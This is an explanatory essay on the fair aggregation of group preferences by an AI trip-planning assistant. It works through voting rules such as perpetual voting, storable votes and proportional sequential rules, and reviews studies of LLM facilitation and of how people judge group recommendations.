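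The assistant has to define each constraint carefully. If Dev is allergic to peanuts, he may need a kitchen that can keep them out of his food. Excluding every restaurant with peanuts on the menu could rule out good options without making him any safer. When someone has a disability, the assistant often needs to check the whole route, because a wheelchair user can't reach a step-free boat if the pier has stairs. A budget firmly limits what one person can pay, but the group may still be able to choose something more expensive. If Chloe can spend €40 and the boat costs €45 per person, the four others could each add €1.25. They may be glad to, but Chloe may not want to accept the money, so the assistant should ask her privately before mentioning the gap to anyone else.

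Claims of conscience are harder to classify. Suppose Ben doesn't eat meat for religious reasons. Scanlon's example of the monument builder suggests that Ben's friends don't have to help him practise his religion just because his conviction is strong. But Ben is only asking not to have to break his own rule, and what he eats is a personal matter. That justifies choosing a restaurant where he can eat, but not stopping his friends from ordering meat.

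People can also gain an advantage under constraints by presenting a wish as a need. "I can't do hikes" removes an outing, while "I'd rather not" only lowers its score slightly. Some people do this deliberately, but many say "can't" without meaning to deceive anyone. A confident traveller may list six requirements while a shy one with a real injury lists none. The assistant should therefore ask everyone the same specific questions, such as how far they can comfortably walk.

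Even when everyone's requirements are honest, the group may find no restaurant that meets them all. If each of five requirements independently rules out half of a town's forty restaurants, only about one remains. If none remains, the assistant shouldn't quietly drop the requirement that is easiest to ignore. It can identify which requirements conflict and ask the people who set them whether any can change, starting with price and distance and leaving allergies alone. It may also have to tell the group that it found nothing suitable, which is better than booking a place where someone can't eat safely.

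### Vetoes and minimum ratings

A veto lets a member remove an option without giving a reason. This protects privacy, since Eva can strike the hike without mentioning her knee, but she could also strike it just because hiking bores her. She could even strike the boat trip to get the museum, overriding her four friends and leaving each of them one point worse off.

Limiting everyone to one veto reduces this power, but not enough when there are few options. Five people with a veto each can remove all three outings. To guarantee that one is left, the assistant has to offer at least six. The economist Hervé Moulin developed a proportional version in 1981, in which a group's power to block options grows with its share of the members. With three outings, one friend out of five can't block any. Eva would get her first veto only with six options on the list, which is enough for all five friends to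 veto one each and still have an outing left.

The members could also take turns striking one outing each until only one is left. If Eva goes first, she strikes the hike, Ana strikes the museum, and the group takes the boat trip. If Ana and Ben go first, they can strike the museum and the boat trip, and everybody hikes. Whoever sets the order may therefore decide the outing.

A minimum-rating threshold, as in the "average without misery" method, gives every member a veto. If any rating below 3 removes an option, Eva's honest 0 removes the hike. She can get the museum by also rating the boat trip 2, and Ana can retaliate by rating the museum 2, which leaves no options. The assistant can limit these vetoes by asking the reason for a low rating instead of removing the option automatically. It would then remove the hike for an injured knee but count a low rating given out of boredom like any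 other.

### Members whose preferences limit the options

Some software gives certain members this kind of protection without requiring them to give a reason. *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) describes a system that compares what people choose alone with what they choose in groups. It classes people as inflexible if their tastes stay much the same, and as adaptable if their tastes shift and they choose varied items in groups. When a group contains both, the system draws up a shortlist by applying the least-misery rule to the inflexible members. It then ranks only the shortlisted items by the adaptable members' average, so it won't recommend anything else, however much those members would enjoy it.

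If Eva were the only inflexible friend, her protection would depend on the length of the shortlist. A shortlist of one would contain only the museum. A second place would add the boat trip, which the others prefer, and a third would bring back the hike, which would win. The shortlist contains the available options she likes best, whether or not she finds them acceptable, so the system always has something to recommend, but it could recommend an outing she can't manage. She would lose even this protection if she had usually gone along with her friends, because the system would still treat her as adaptable the week after she injured her knee.

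The researchers tested the system on artificial film data they generated to include both inflexible and adaptable users. On the largest dataset, they measured the hit rate, which is how often a system's top twenty films included one the group had watched. For groups that were new to it, the system's hit rate was 88 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the best of the simpler methods. For groups in its training data, its hit rate was 79 per cent, lower than an existing system's 83 per cent. These figures measure how well the system predicts simulated groups' choices, and the simulation included the kinds of behaviour the system was designed to detect. They don't show that real groups would find its priorities fair.

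## Taking turns, splitting up and finding new options

So far the friends have had one free day and one outing that all five must join. Most groups have more options. They may have a whole week together, they can split up for a day, and there may be other outings in town that nobody has thought of.

### Five days instead of one

Suppose the friends have five free days and would rate the three outings the same way every day. Each person's ratings over those days add up to the following totals.

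| Plan for the week | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, each | Eva | Sum for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike every day | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Four hikes, one museum day | 38 | 6 | 158 |
| Three hikes, two museum days | 36 | 12 | 156 |
| Boat trip every day | 35 | 25 | 165 |

Taking turns can divide the days fairly and still leave the minority much worse off than a compromise that is nobody's favourite. With four hikes and a museum day, Eva, who is one of five people in the group, gets her way on one of the five days. But she ends the week with 6 points, while each of her friends has 38. If they took the boat every day instead, each friend would lose 3 points over the week and Eva would gain 19.

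The boat is a good compromise here because Eva likes it nearly as much as the museum. If the friends alternated evenly between the hike and the museum, the other four would average 7 points a day, the same as with the boat, but Eva would average 3 instead of 5. If she had rated the boat below 3, alternating would have been better for her and no worse for the others. An assistant can check any compromise by finding the mix of favourites that gives the majority the same average score and seeing which option leaves the minority better off.

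The totals also leave things out. A fifth boat trip in a row would probably bore everyone, and some disputes have no middle option. Taking turns works only if Eva can bear the days that aren't hers. If her 0 reflects the injured knee, a museum day doesn't make up for four climbs.

### Votes that gain weight after a loss

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) starts with five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a weekly majority vote would always choose French, although choosing French 60% of the time and Indian 40% seems fairer. If their tastes never changed, a timetable would solve this. Lackner wanted rules that also work when options and tastes change from week to week, so his rules take past decisions into account. Each person approves as many options as they like, and under most of the rules their approval counts for more after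 decisions that went against them.

The rule that did best in his formal analysis, Perpetual Consensus, works as follows:

1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each option, the assistant adds up the weights of the members who approve it, ignoring anyone whose weight is 0 or less. The option with the highest total wins.
3. The members whose weights counted towards the winner share a charge equal to the size of the group, which is 5 for the friends.
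4. Everyone's weight then rises by 1.

If each friend approves only their favourite outing, the week looks like this.

| Day | Weight of each of the four | Eva's weight | Total for the hike | Total for the museum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Hike |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Hike |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Museum |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 6 | 0 | Hike |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Hike |

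After the fifth day all the weights are back to 1 and the pattern repeats.

Lackner checked eight rules against three requirements, and only Perpetual Consensus met them all. One requirement is that, when tastes and options stay the same and each person approves only one option, each option wins in proportion to its number of supporters. Another is that unanimous decisions shouldn't affect contested ones. Perpetual PAV, which fails this requirement, gives a member who has been satisfied *k* times a weight of 1/(*k* + 1). Eva's museum then ties with the hike on the fourth day, but if all five friends first agree on a pizza, the tie doesn't come until the seventh contested day. An assistant that counted every unanimous decision this way could postpone her turn indefinitely.

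The remaining requirement limits how many decisions in a row can go against one member. In a group of five, one person can lose at most nine in a row under Perpetual Consensus and at most seven under a simpler rule, Perpetual Reset. These are worst cases, but streaks of that length are long for a group making decisions on a holiday.

Lackner also measures influence, dividing one unit for each decision equally among the people who approve it. With four hikes and one museum day, each of the four friends gets a quarter of a unit from each hike, and Eva gets a whole unit from the museum day. All five therefore have equal influence, even though Eva gets only one day she wants and the others get four. Perpetual Equality, a rule that always favours whoever has had the fewest approved decisions, would give Eva two museum days out of five. Lackner counts that as a failure of proportionality, which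 is reasonable for a department or a club, where a faction of one shouldn't get nearly as many decisions as a faction of forty. Among five friends, trying to give everyone a similar number of good days seems at least as defensible.

Perpetual Quota, which tries to match each member's satisfaction to the support their choices have, performed best overall in 10,000 simulated sequences of 20 decisions by 20 voters. Repeated lotteries, in which members narrow down the options in random order, did worse than most of the perpetual rules because luck takes many decisions to even out. The simulated voters were honest, but real ones could gain by hiding an approval. If Ana is sure the hike will win anyway, she can pretend not to want it and keep her voting weight for a later decision.

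The decision is also hard to explain. A follow-up paper, also called *Perpetual Voting* (2021), points out that the weights in Perpetual Consensus take extra effort to calculate and explain. It would be hard, for example, to explain to a group of friends why Eva's weight is now −1. Rules that *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) calls loss-based are easier to explain, because a member's weight depends only on how often they have lost. People can understand and dispute a reason like "Eva has missed out three times, so today her vote counts for four."

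How the assistant asks for approvals can matter more than which of these rules it uses. The boat trip never appears in the schedule above because it is nobody's favourite. If the assistant asks which outings each person would be happy with, the four might name the hike and the boat, and Eva the boat and the museum. All five would then approve the boat, and Perpetual Consensus would choose it every day.

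### Saving votes for the days that matter

Approvals don't show that Eva cares more about one decision than another. In *Storable Votes*, Casella (2002) proposed a way for members to express such differences, with the European Union in mind. A committee meets regularly to decide between two options. At each meeting, members can cast their vote or store it for later, and the option with the most votes wins.

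Suppose the friends disagree about lunch on four days and about the hike and the boat on the fifth. Eva hardly minds where they eat, so she can store her four lunch votes and cast five on the last day, when the boat wins by 5 to 4. But if her friends expect this and store two votes between them, the hike wins by 6 to 5. Storing votes also helps Eva less if the dispute is always about the hike and the boat. Five stored votes would then get her one boat trip, worth 5 points, while going on the boat every day would be worth 25.

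Casella found that storing votes typically raises members' expected welfare. Her analysis suggests that it does so if there are enough voters, their preferences are not too polarised, or the series of decisions is long enough. Five people on a week's holiday with one persistent dispute may not meet any of these conditions. Storable votes also don't guarantee a minority a fair share. As Lackner notes, its members have to save and use their votes strategically to get one.

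In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) tested a simple version with data from the 2006 student elections at Columbia University. Students said in which contest they would have used one bonus vote, and the researchers estimated how these votes would have changed the results. When the minority had particularly strong preferences, it had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85 to 95 per cent chance that total welfare rose. When both sides felt equally strongly, the effect was smaller and more variable. The bonus votes were hypothetical, so the students had little reason to use them tactically.

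### Guaranteed shares for people who agree

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, wanted guarantees that don't depend on the minority's skill. Their guarantees cover every set of members who agree with one another, so nobody has to decide in advance who the minority is. In a group of *n* people, suppose that a set of members agrees on at least one option in each of *k* rounds. If the set has at least

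*ℓ* × *n* / *k*

members, the rule owes it *ℓ* decisions. Eva always agrees with herself, so in a group of five the rule owes her one decision in five and two in ten. On a four-day holiday it owes her nothing, and in a group chat of twenty she would have to wait for twenty decisions.

The guarantee has a weaker and a stronger version. Suppose Dev and Eva both approve the museum every day, but Dev would also approve the aquarium and Eva the botanical garden. As two of the five people, they can claim two of the five days. The weaker version requires that at least one of them enjoy each of those two days, so a day at the aquarium and a day at the garden are enough, even though each person enjoys only one. The stronger version requires that at least one of them enjoy two days. For Eva on her own, the two versions guarantee the same thing.

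The paper studies three rules, all adapted from methods for electing committees. Sequential Phragmén, based on an 1894 proposal for the Swedish parliament, treats each decision as a load of 1 that its supporters carry. For each option, the assistant works out how to spread the new load over the option's supporters, on top of what they already carry, so that the largest total any of them carries is as small as possible. It then picks the option for which this largest total is smallest. Each hike adds a quarter to the load of each of the four friends. On the fourth day, another hike would bring each of them to 1, the same load Eva would carry for a museum visit. The two outings tie, so Eva gets the museum on the fourth or fifth day, depending on how the tie is broken.

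The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone 1 unit of play money. Every decision costs the number of people divided by the number of days, which here is also 1. The assistant picks the option that its supporters can buy with the smallest maximum payment per person. The four each pay a quarter of a unit per hike, so they run out of money after four days. On the fifth day, only Eva has money left, and she buys the museum visit.

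Proportional Approval Voting scores whole schedules. For each member, the first decision they approve of adds 1 to a schedule's score, the second adds ½, the third ⅓, and so on. If four members want only hikes and one wants only museums, four hikes and one museum day score about 9.33, five hikes 9.13, and three hikes and two museum days 8.83.

| Rule | What the assistant must know in advance | What it guarantees |
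|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing about later days | The weaker version, even for people who agree on only some days |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of days | The stronger version, but only for people who agree every day |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Everyone's approvals for every day | The stronger version, even for people who agree on only some days |

Planning ahead also helps when people agree on only some of the decisions. In an example from the paper, seven people make seven decisions. Five of them always want the same thing, while the other two agree with each other only in the first two rounds. Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares give the five their way in the first five rounds, then satisfy the other two people once each. Giving the pair the first two rounds would have satisfied both of them twice, and the five would still have had their way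 five times. An assistant that asks about the whole week before it books the first day can avoid missing such overlaps.

None of these guarantees depends on how much a decision matters. Under such a rule, Eva's choice of café can count as her one decision in five, and the group can then overrule her about going up the mountain. Chandak and colleagues mention weighting issues by importance as a possible extension, because some issues may be more critical to a minority. But people could then gain by exaggerating how much an issue matters to them. They note that even without weights, no proportional rule of this kind can stop people from gaining by misreporting what they approve.

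In their simulations, taking the most popular option every time necessarily gave the highest average satisfaction, but it often left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost nothing. The proportional rules served these voters much better. The researchers also applied the rules to voting records from American elections in 2020 and 2022. There, Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

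The experiment most relevant to AI assistants used the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The researchers trained a preference model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 decisions with options that the countries disagreed about. They also trained one combined model on the same number of answers from every country. Despite this balanced training data, in 84 per cent of the rounds the combined model made the same choice as a vote for the most popular option, and it spread satisfaction less equally than the proportional rules did. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) similarly distinguishes between applying one collective scoring formula repeatedly and combining preferences separately for each decision. An assistant that combines five friends' tastes into one profile and reuses it every morning will probably keep suggesting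 hikes if most of them prefer hiking.

### When the group splits up

The friends could also do different things. Suppose the four go hiking and Eva spends the day on her own, which she rates *s*. Suppose also that her absence makes the hike worse by *c* points for each of the others. The sum of the ratings is then

4 × (8 − *c*) + *s* = 32 − 4*c* + *s*

The shared boat trip has a sum of 33, so the additive rule prefers splitting up when *s* > 1 + 4*c*.

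| Cost to each of the others (*c*) | Eva's day alone (*s*) | Sum if they split up | Compared with the boat trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 37 | The others gain 0.5 each and Eva gains 2 |
| 1.1 | 6 | 33.6 | The others lose 0.1 each and Eva gains 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 31 | The others lose 1 each and Eva gains 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 34 | The others gain 1 each and Eva loses 3 |

Splitting up is clearly a good answer in the top row, where everyone prefers it to the boat. This happens whenever *c* is below 1 and *s* is above 5. Eva gets a quiet day in the museum, and the others get their summit.

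In the bottom row, the additive rule also leads to splitting up, but Eva would rather be on the boat with her friends than alone at the hotel. The less the others would miss her, the more likely this result becomes. Splitting up would exclude her here, even if the assistant presents it as a personalised itinerary. She may always stay behind, since joining an outing is a personal matter, but that freedom doesn't justify the others ignoring her preferences when they choose. The assistant should therefore ask her, while the boat is still available, whether she would rather spend the day alone than go on the boat. If it asks after booking the hike, she can only choose between the hike and the hotel.

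Splitting up can also work less well when it is repeated. One day apart in a week may suit everybody, but by the fourth Eva is spending most of the holiday without her friends, and her *s* has probably fallen. If she stays behind because of her knee and the group keeps choosing steep trails, each split may look voluntary although she never had a real alternative. An assistant that plans the whole week can count the days each person spends apart from the group and suggest something shared before one person has many more than the others. It can also look for ways to split up for only part of a day, such as a hike that ends at a lakeside restaurant where Eva meets the others for lunch.

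### Searching for an option nobody proposed

A lunch by the lake is already a new option. To find others, the assistant needs to know the reasons for people's ratings. If the four like the hike for the view and the fresh air, and Eva dislikes the climb, the assistant can look for a way to get the view without the climb. A cable car to the summit might work. Suppose the four rate it 8, the same as the hike, and Eva rates it 7. Its ratings add up to 39, and the lowest is 7. It also beats the hike in a majority vote, because Eva prefers it and the others like both equally. Majority rule, the additive rule and the least-misery rule now all select the cable car, so the friends no longer need to settle which rule is fair.

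Language models are good at producing such suggestions, but they can also suggest outings that are no longer possible, such as a ride on a cable car that closed in 2019. The assistant has to check the timetable, the price and the walk from the upper station before it mentions the idea. It should then let the friends rate the new outing themselves, since it can only guess that Eva would give it a 7. Searching for something that suits everyone can also put pressure on Eva, if each new proposal is a slightly shorter hike and each refusal makes her look more difficult. If two or three serious attempts fail, the assistant should say so and return to the original list.

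### Drafting a compromise

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that drafts written compromises, which they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting method based on pairwise comparisons and showed the group the winning statement. The members then wrote critiques, which the system used to produce a revised statement in the same way.

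The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators by a modest 56 to 44 per cent. Group members often moved closer together during the exercise. The researchers compared the texts numerically to see whose views the statements reflected, and found that successful statements incorporated dissenting voices while still respecting the majority. The chance to criticise a draft probably matters for this, because the voting step alone doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels.

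It is easier to fit two views into a statement than into an outing. All five friends could endorse "We want to be outdoors, and nobody should have to do more than they can manage" and still not know whether to book the trail or the boat. An assistant could use such a statement as a criterion when searching for options, but it shouldn't treat agreement on the wording as agreement on the plan.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, studied a facilitator that leaves both the drafting and the decision to people. They recruited 414 participants online and asked them, in 138 groups of three, to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every participant saw four attributes that the whole group could see and two that nobody else could. One candidate had the most exceptional attributes, but each person's own information pointed to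 a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only if its members shared what they knew.

A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, a language model wrote to each member privately, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. After new messages, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. If the highest score was above 70, the system sent a message of that kind. The model had no access to the candidates' attributes or the right answer.

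Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) agreed on the correct candidate. Facilitation was tested with private and with public messages, and in each case 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) did so. The odds of a correct choice were 2.69 times as high with either kind of facilitation, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28. Facilitated groups also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement with a choice. Participation didn't become more equal, however, as the distribution of words among members was about the same with and without a facilitator.

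This is good evidence that a facilitator can help when one person knows something the others need. Dev may have read that the trail is icy, or Eva may know that the museum closes on Mondays. But the study didn't test a conflict of wishes. Its question had a correct answer, and all three participants earned a bonus if they agreed on it, so more agreement was better. Among the friends, more agreement might mean they found a plan everyone likes, or it might mean Eva gave in. The participants were also strangers who met once, and Córdova and colleagues didn't compare the model with a trained human facilitator.

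Participants rated the private facilitator lower than the shared one on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that it told each member something different. So an assistant that asks the friends about health or money in private should tell the whole group that it is asking everyone the same questions. The prompt to consider an alternative could also help Eva. If her friends all agree on the hike within a minute, the assistant can ask whether anyone has thought about the boat, so that she doesn't have to be the one who objects.

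## Which group choices people judge fair

Philosophical arguments haven't settled whether the friends should hike, take the boat or visit the museum. Researchers have also studied what ordinary people think about questions like this, usually by showing them a group's ratings and a proposed choice and asking whether the choice is fair to everyone. A few have instead watched real groups decide, then asked the members how they felt about the result.

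### Television evenings and city trips

In 2004, the computer scientist Judith Masthoff published two experiments on choosing television programmes for people who watch together. In the first, participants looked at a small group's ratings, decided what the group should watch and explained their reasoning. They often averaged the ratings or avoided programmes that someone would hate. In the second, participants saw lists produced by different rules and judged how satisfied the viewers would be. They expected viewers to be most satisfied with the lists made by multiplying the ratings. People seemed to favour different rules when making a choice than when judging one.

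Delic, Neidhardt and colleagues (2016), in *Observing Group Decision Making Processes*, studied 78 students in 24 real groups of two to four. Each student rated ten European cities from 1 to 5, then each group agreed on one they would like to visit together. The group's choice was not the favourite of 40 students, but 27 of them still said they were excited about it, compared with 35 of the 38 whose favourite was chosen.

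This is encouraging evidence that losing a group decision need not spoil the trip. However, most students who lost their favourite probably got a city they liked anyway, since 87 per cent agreed that many of the cities were appealing and only 8 per cent of the ratings were a 1. Ana, too, would get something she liked if the friends took the boat, but Eva would get an outing she rates 0. The students also didn't have to travel to the city they chose, so it was easy to be gracious about losing.

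Larger groups were less likely to satisfy everyone. Every member was satisfied in five of the six pairs, but in only four of the twelve groups of four. The usual rules also predicted the groups' choices poorly. The product rule picked the group's first choice about 34 per cent of the time, the additive rule 33 per cent and the least-misery rule 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a random guess among the ten cities. The researchers later extended their observations to 200 people choosing between European capitals. In 2020 some of the same researchers reported that satisfaction in real travel groups was generally lower when members' tastes differed more.

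### Four kinds of disagreement

Members' tastes can diverge in several ways, and a rule that seems fair for one kind of disagreement may not for another. In 2023 Francesco Barile and colleagues tested this with 288 people online, using invented groups of five friends who had each rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. There were four kinds of group:

- In a uniform group, everyone has similar tastes.
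- In a divergent group, everyone's tastes differ.
- In a coalitional group, there are two subgroups, each with similar tastes that differ from the other's.
- In a minority group, everyone has similar tastes except one member.

The five friends on holiday are a minority group because only Eva's tastes differ from the others'. If Dev shared her tastes, the five would be a coalitional group.

Each participant saw one group of each kind. The group had already eaten at three restaurants and didn't want to return to them yet, and a computer program recommended a fourth. Each participant saw recommendations from only one of six rules. Three were the additive rule, the least-misery rule and approval voting. The fourth was turn-based choice, which lets the members pick one after another, and the fifth was "most pleasure", which takes the option with the highest rating from any single member. The sixth,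 called "majority", compares the options' most common ratings rather than pairs of options, although both methods would choose the hike for the five friends.

Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how much they agreed that the recommendation was fair to all members, that the members would agree on it, and that the members would be satisfied. Each participant assessed four groups, for a total of 1,152 assessments.

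Across all six rules, participants gave lower scores for minority and divergent groups than for uniform and coalitional ones. The best rule also varied with the kind of group. "Most pleasure" was among the best for uniform groups, where anything that delights one member will probably suit the rest, but it was the worst for minority groups. Turn-based choice and the majority rule did well for coalitional groups. The additive rule scored highest for minority groups, but its lead over most of the others was not statistically significant.

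The same team had run a simpler experiment with 399 people, in which four friends chose between three restaurants and one friend's tastes differed from the rest. Participants judged the least-misery rule fairer than the majority rule and approval voting. But when Thi Ngoc Trang Tran and colleagues used the same ratings in 2019, the least-misery rule did worse than both of those and the additive rule. Their participants had evaluated six rules in a row and rated the explanations, while Barile's had each seen a single rule and rated the recommendation. People may find a compromise fair when they see it alone, but dull when they compare it with a restaurant that three of the four friends love.

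Consistent with these results, *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) finds no clear conclusion in the literature about which rule suits which application. The survey connects this to Arrow's theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply to most of the rules here. A simpler explanation is that people's sense of fairness depends on the group in front of them and on what they can compare the choice with.

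### A model trained on people's judgments

If the best rule varies from group to group, an assistant could choose a rule for each group separately. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built a system that does this with a language model trained to predict people's judgments:

1. The researchers took the 1,152 assessments from the earlier experiment and set 262 aside for testing.
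2. For the other 890, they had a large model, DeepSeek-V3, write short justifications for the scores that people had given. Several versions of each made 5,318 training examples.
3. They trained two small open models to read a group's ratings and a recommendation, then produce a justification and a score. The better one was a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters.
4. For a new group, the system works out what each of the six rules would recommend. The trained model assesses each recommendation five times for fairness, agreement and satisfaction, and the system chooses the one with the highest average.

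The justifications in the second step are guesses. DeepSeek-V3 was given a person's fairness score for a restaurant, such as −2, but not the person's reason for it. The trained model therefore learned people's scores along with reasons that DeepSeek-V3 had supplied.

Waterschoot and colleagues first checked whether the trained model's scores were distributed like people's. Its average fairness score was 0.33, fairly close to the human average of 0.55, whereas an untrained Llama model's average was too high, at 1.82. This is a weak test of judgment, because a model could give the right number of high and low scores but assign them to the wrong restaurants. Asking people about the recommendations the model selected was more informative.

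The researchers recruited 284 new participants and created 16 new groups, four of each kind. As before, each participant judged one group of each kind and saw recommendations from a single source, either one of the six rules or the trained model. The average scores, on a scale from −3 to 3, were as follows.

| Source of the recommendation | Fair to all | Members will be satisfied | Members will agree |
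|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's pick | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-based choice | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive rule | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least-misery rule | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The differences in the first column are not statistically significant overall (p = 0.068), so they don't support a ranking. If the source made no difference to fairness, scores would still vary at least this much about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers had set the limit for significance at 1.7 per cent because they were testing three measures. Agreement met that limit (p = 0.012), but satisfaction did not (p = 0.032). All the averages lie between neutral and mild agreement, and individual scores varied widely. The model's lead over the additive rule in fairness, 0.31 points, is less than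 a fifth of the standard deviation.

The kind of group had a much clearer effect (p < 0.001), and so did the interaction between group and source. The recommendations people found fair therefore depended on how the members disagreed, which supports choosing a rule for each group more than it supports any one rule. Across all groups, participants rated the model's picks fairer than the majority rule's (p = 0.006), but this comparison is only suggestive because the overall test for fairness failed.

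The clearest gain in fairness was for coalitional groups, where participants preferred the model's picks to those of the additive rule and approval voting. The model used a different rule for each of the four coalitional groups. The additive rule may have done poorly there because adding up ratings can favour the larger subgroup dinner after dinner.

In other cases the model's picks often matched those of a simple rule. The model used the additive rule for six of the 16 groups and turn-based choice for four. For those first six groups, participants who saw the model's picks judged the same restaurants as those who saw the additive rule's, so any real advantage over the additive rule must come from the other ten. The method is also slow, because it needs 30 assessments for each group, which can take several minutes on some hardware. Friends planning next month's trip could wait that long,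 but it would probably be too long for a live chat.

### One person against four

For minority groups like Eva's, the model used the additive rule twice and turn-based choice twice, and never the majority rule or the least-misery rule. Participants expected the members to be more satisfied with the model's picks than with those of the majority rule (p < 0.001) or "most pleasure" (p = 0.004). They also expected the members to be more likely to agree on the model's picks than on the majority rule's (p = 0.002).

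Waterschoot and colleagues report no significant advantage in fairness for minority groups, so their evidence against the majority rule in these groups concerns people's expectations of how satisfied the members would be. The evidence also doesn't show that people want to protect the worst-off member regardless of the effect on the others, since the least-misery rule scored slightly below the additive rule on all three measures across the whole study.

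For the five friends, the model's top two rules can lead to different outings. The additive rule leads to the boat. Under turn-taking, whoever goes first chooses, which means the hike unless that person is Eva. Taking turns suited the experiments better than it suits a single free day, because the groups had already eaten out three times. A fourth dinner that suits only one friend looks fair if the others have had their turns, but choosing the only outing of the holiday to suit one friend might look selfish.

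The experiments also leave out most of what would matter to Eva's friends. Participants could see that one member rated a restaurant 1, but couldn't tell whether this person disliked the decor or couldn't get a wheelchair through the door. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would treat an injured knee differently from boredom. Also, with only five possible ratings for ten restaurants, some restaurants must tie on their lowest rating, so the least-misery rule often can't distinguish between them.

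### Explanations for the person who loses

An assistant that overrules Eva can tell her why, but studies conflict on whether explanations improve people's opinions of a group recommendation. Tran and colleagues found that explanations of the additive and majority rules improved people's impressions the most. Participants rated the explanation itself, however, so their opinion of the rule may have influenced their rating. Barile and colleagues later compared the same recommendations with and without an explanation in two experiments, and neither showed a significant difference in perceived fairness, agreement or satisfaction. Van Kuijk, Mahmoudi and colleagues also describe the literature as conflicting in *An Argumentative Framework for Generating Explainable Group Recommendations*.

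An explanation might still help people understand a decision, even if it doesn't make it seem fairer. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 271 people, using only minority groups. Participants saw recommendations from the additive rule, the least-misery rule or approval voting. A third received no explanation, a third a sentence about the rule, and a third the same sentence with a bar chart. After six practice cases, they had to predict a recommendation, spot an incorrect one and work out which change in the ratings would alter the result.

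On average they answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly. Neither the sentence nor the chart made a significant difference, but the rule did. Compared with people who saw approval voting, those who saw the least-misery rule answered more questions correctly, and those who saw the additive rule felt they understood their rule better. A simple rule may make an assistant's choices easier to understand than a longer explanation of a complicated rule would.

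The questions about changing the result were the hardest. Participants got 52 per cent right without an explanation and 54 per cent with the explanatory sentence. Yet Eva would probably most like to know what she or the others would have had to say for the group to go somewhere else, and the assistant can calculate that for her. Under the additive rule, it could tell Dev that the boat beats the hike by one point and that he would have reversed the result by rating the hike slightly higher, though this would also teach him how to exaggerate next time.

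These results may underestimate the effect of explanations in a real chat. Every participant could see all five members' ratings and the restaurants they had already visited, so even those without an explanation had most of the facts. If the assistant collects ratings privately, Eva sees only her own ratings and the booking, so a sentence about the rule might be the only other information she has for judging whether the choice was fair.

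The explanation has to be true, however. For the least-misery rule, participants read that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant. That would be true of the museum, which all five friends rate 6. But the rule would also select an outing that Eva rates 1 out of 10 if every alternative had a 0 from someone. The same explanation would then be false, and it would be unlikely to make Eva feel better.

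*Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) discusses a more promising kind of explanation, which shows members one another's constraints so that they can decide how to adapt their own requirements. "The pier has steps, and one of us needs a step-free route" gives the group a specific problem to solve, if the person concerned is happy to share that need. This is useful before the decision, while Eva can still suggest another pier.

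None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helps an overruled member accept the result. Eva might understand that four ratings outweighed hers and object more strongly because of it.

### Judging for others and living with the result

Most participants in these studies were outsiders who judged invented people's dinners. Outsiders have an advantage in judging fairness because they gain nothing from either answer. They are less reliable judges of whether the group's members will be satisfied, because they don't know them. Waterschoot and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which participants gave their own ratings and judged recommendations as members of the group. They say it also found strong results for the adding and turn-taking rules. The preference for these rules is therefore less likely to be limited to outsiders.

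The stakes were also low, since the restaurants had no names and a bad dinner lasts only two hours. According to *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems*, people prefer different rules for cars, financial services and apartments than for restaurants and films. A free day on holiday is somewhere in between. The participants in the 2026 experiment were English speakers from an online panel, and about six in ten were 35 or younger. The results may therefore not hold for a family with grandparents or in countries where people expect the eldest to decide.

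Even a perfect survey of opinion wouldn't settle what is fair. People can judge an outcome fair because they have overlooked something or are used to seeing the same person give way. Using a trained model to choose the rule is also circular. To decide how to weigh Eva's wishes against her friends', the system averages scores for fairness, agreement and satisfaction, which are modelled on strangers' opinions. If nine strangers find it mildly fair to send her up the mountain and one finds it outrageous, the average hides the objection, just as a sum of ratings can hide Eva's 0.

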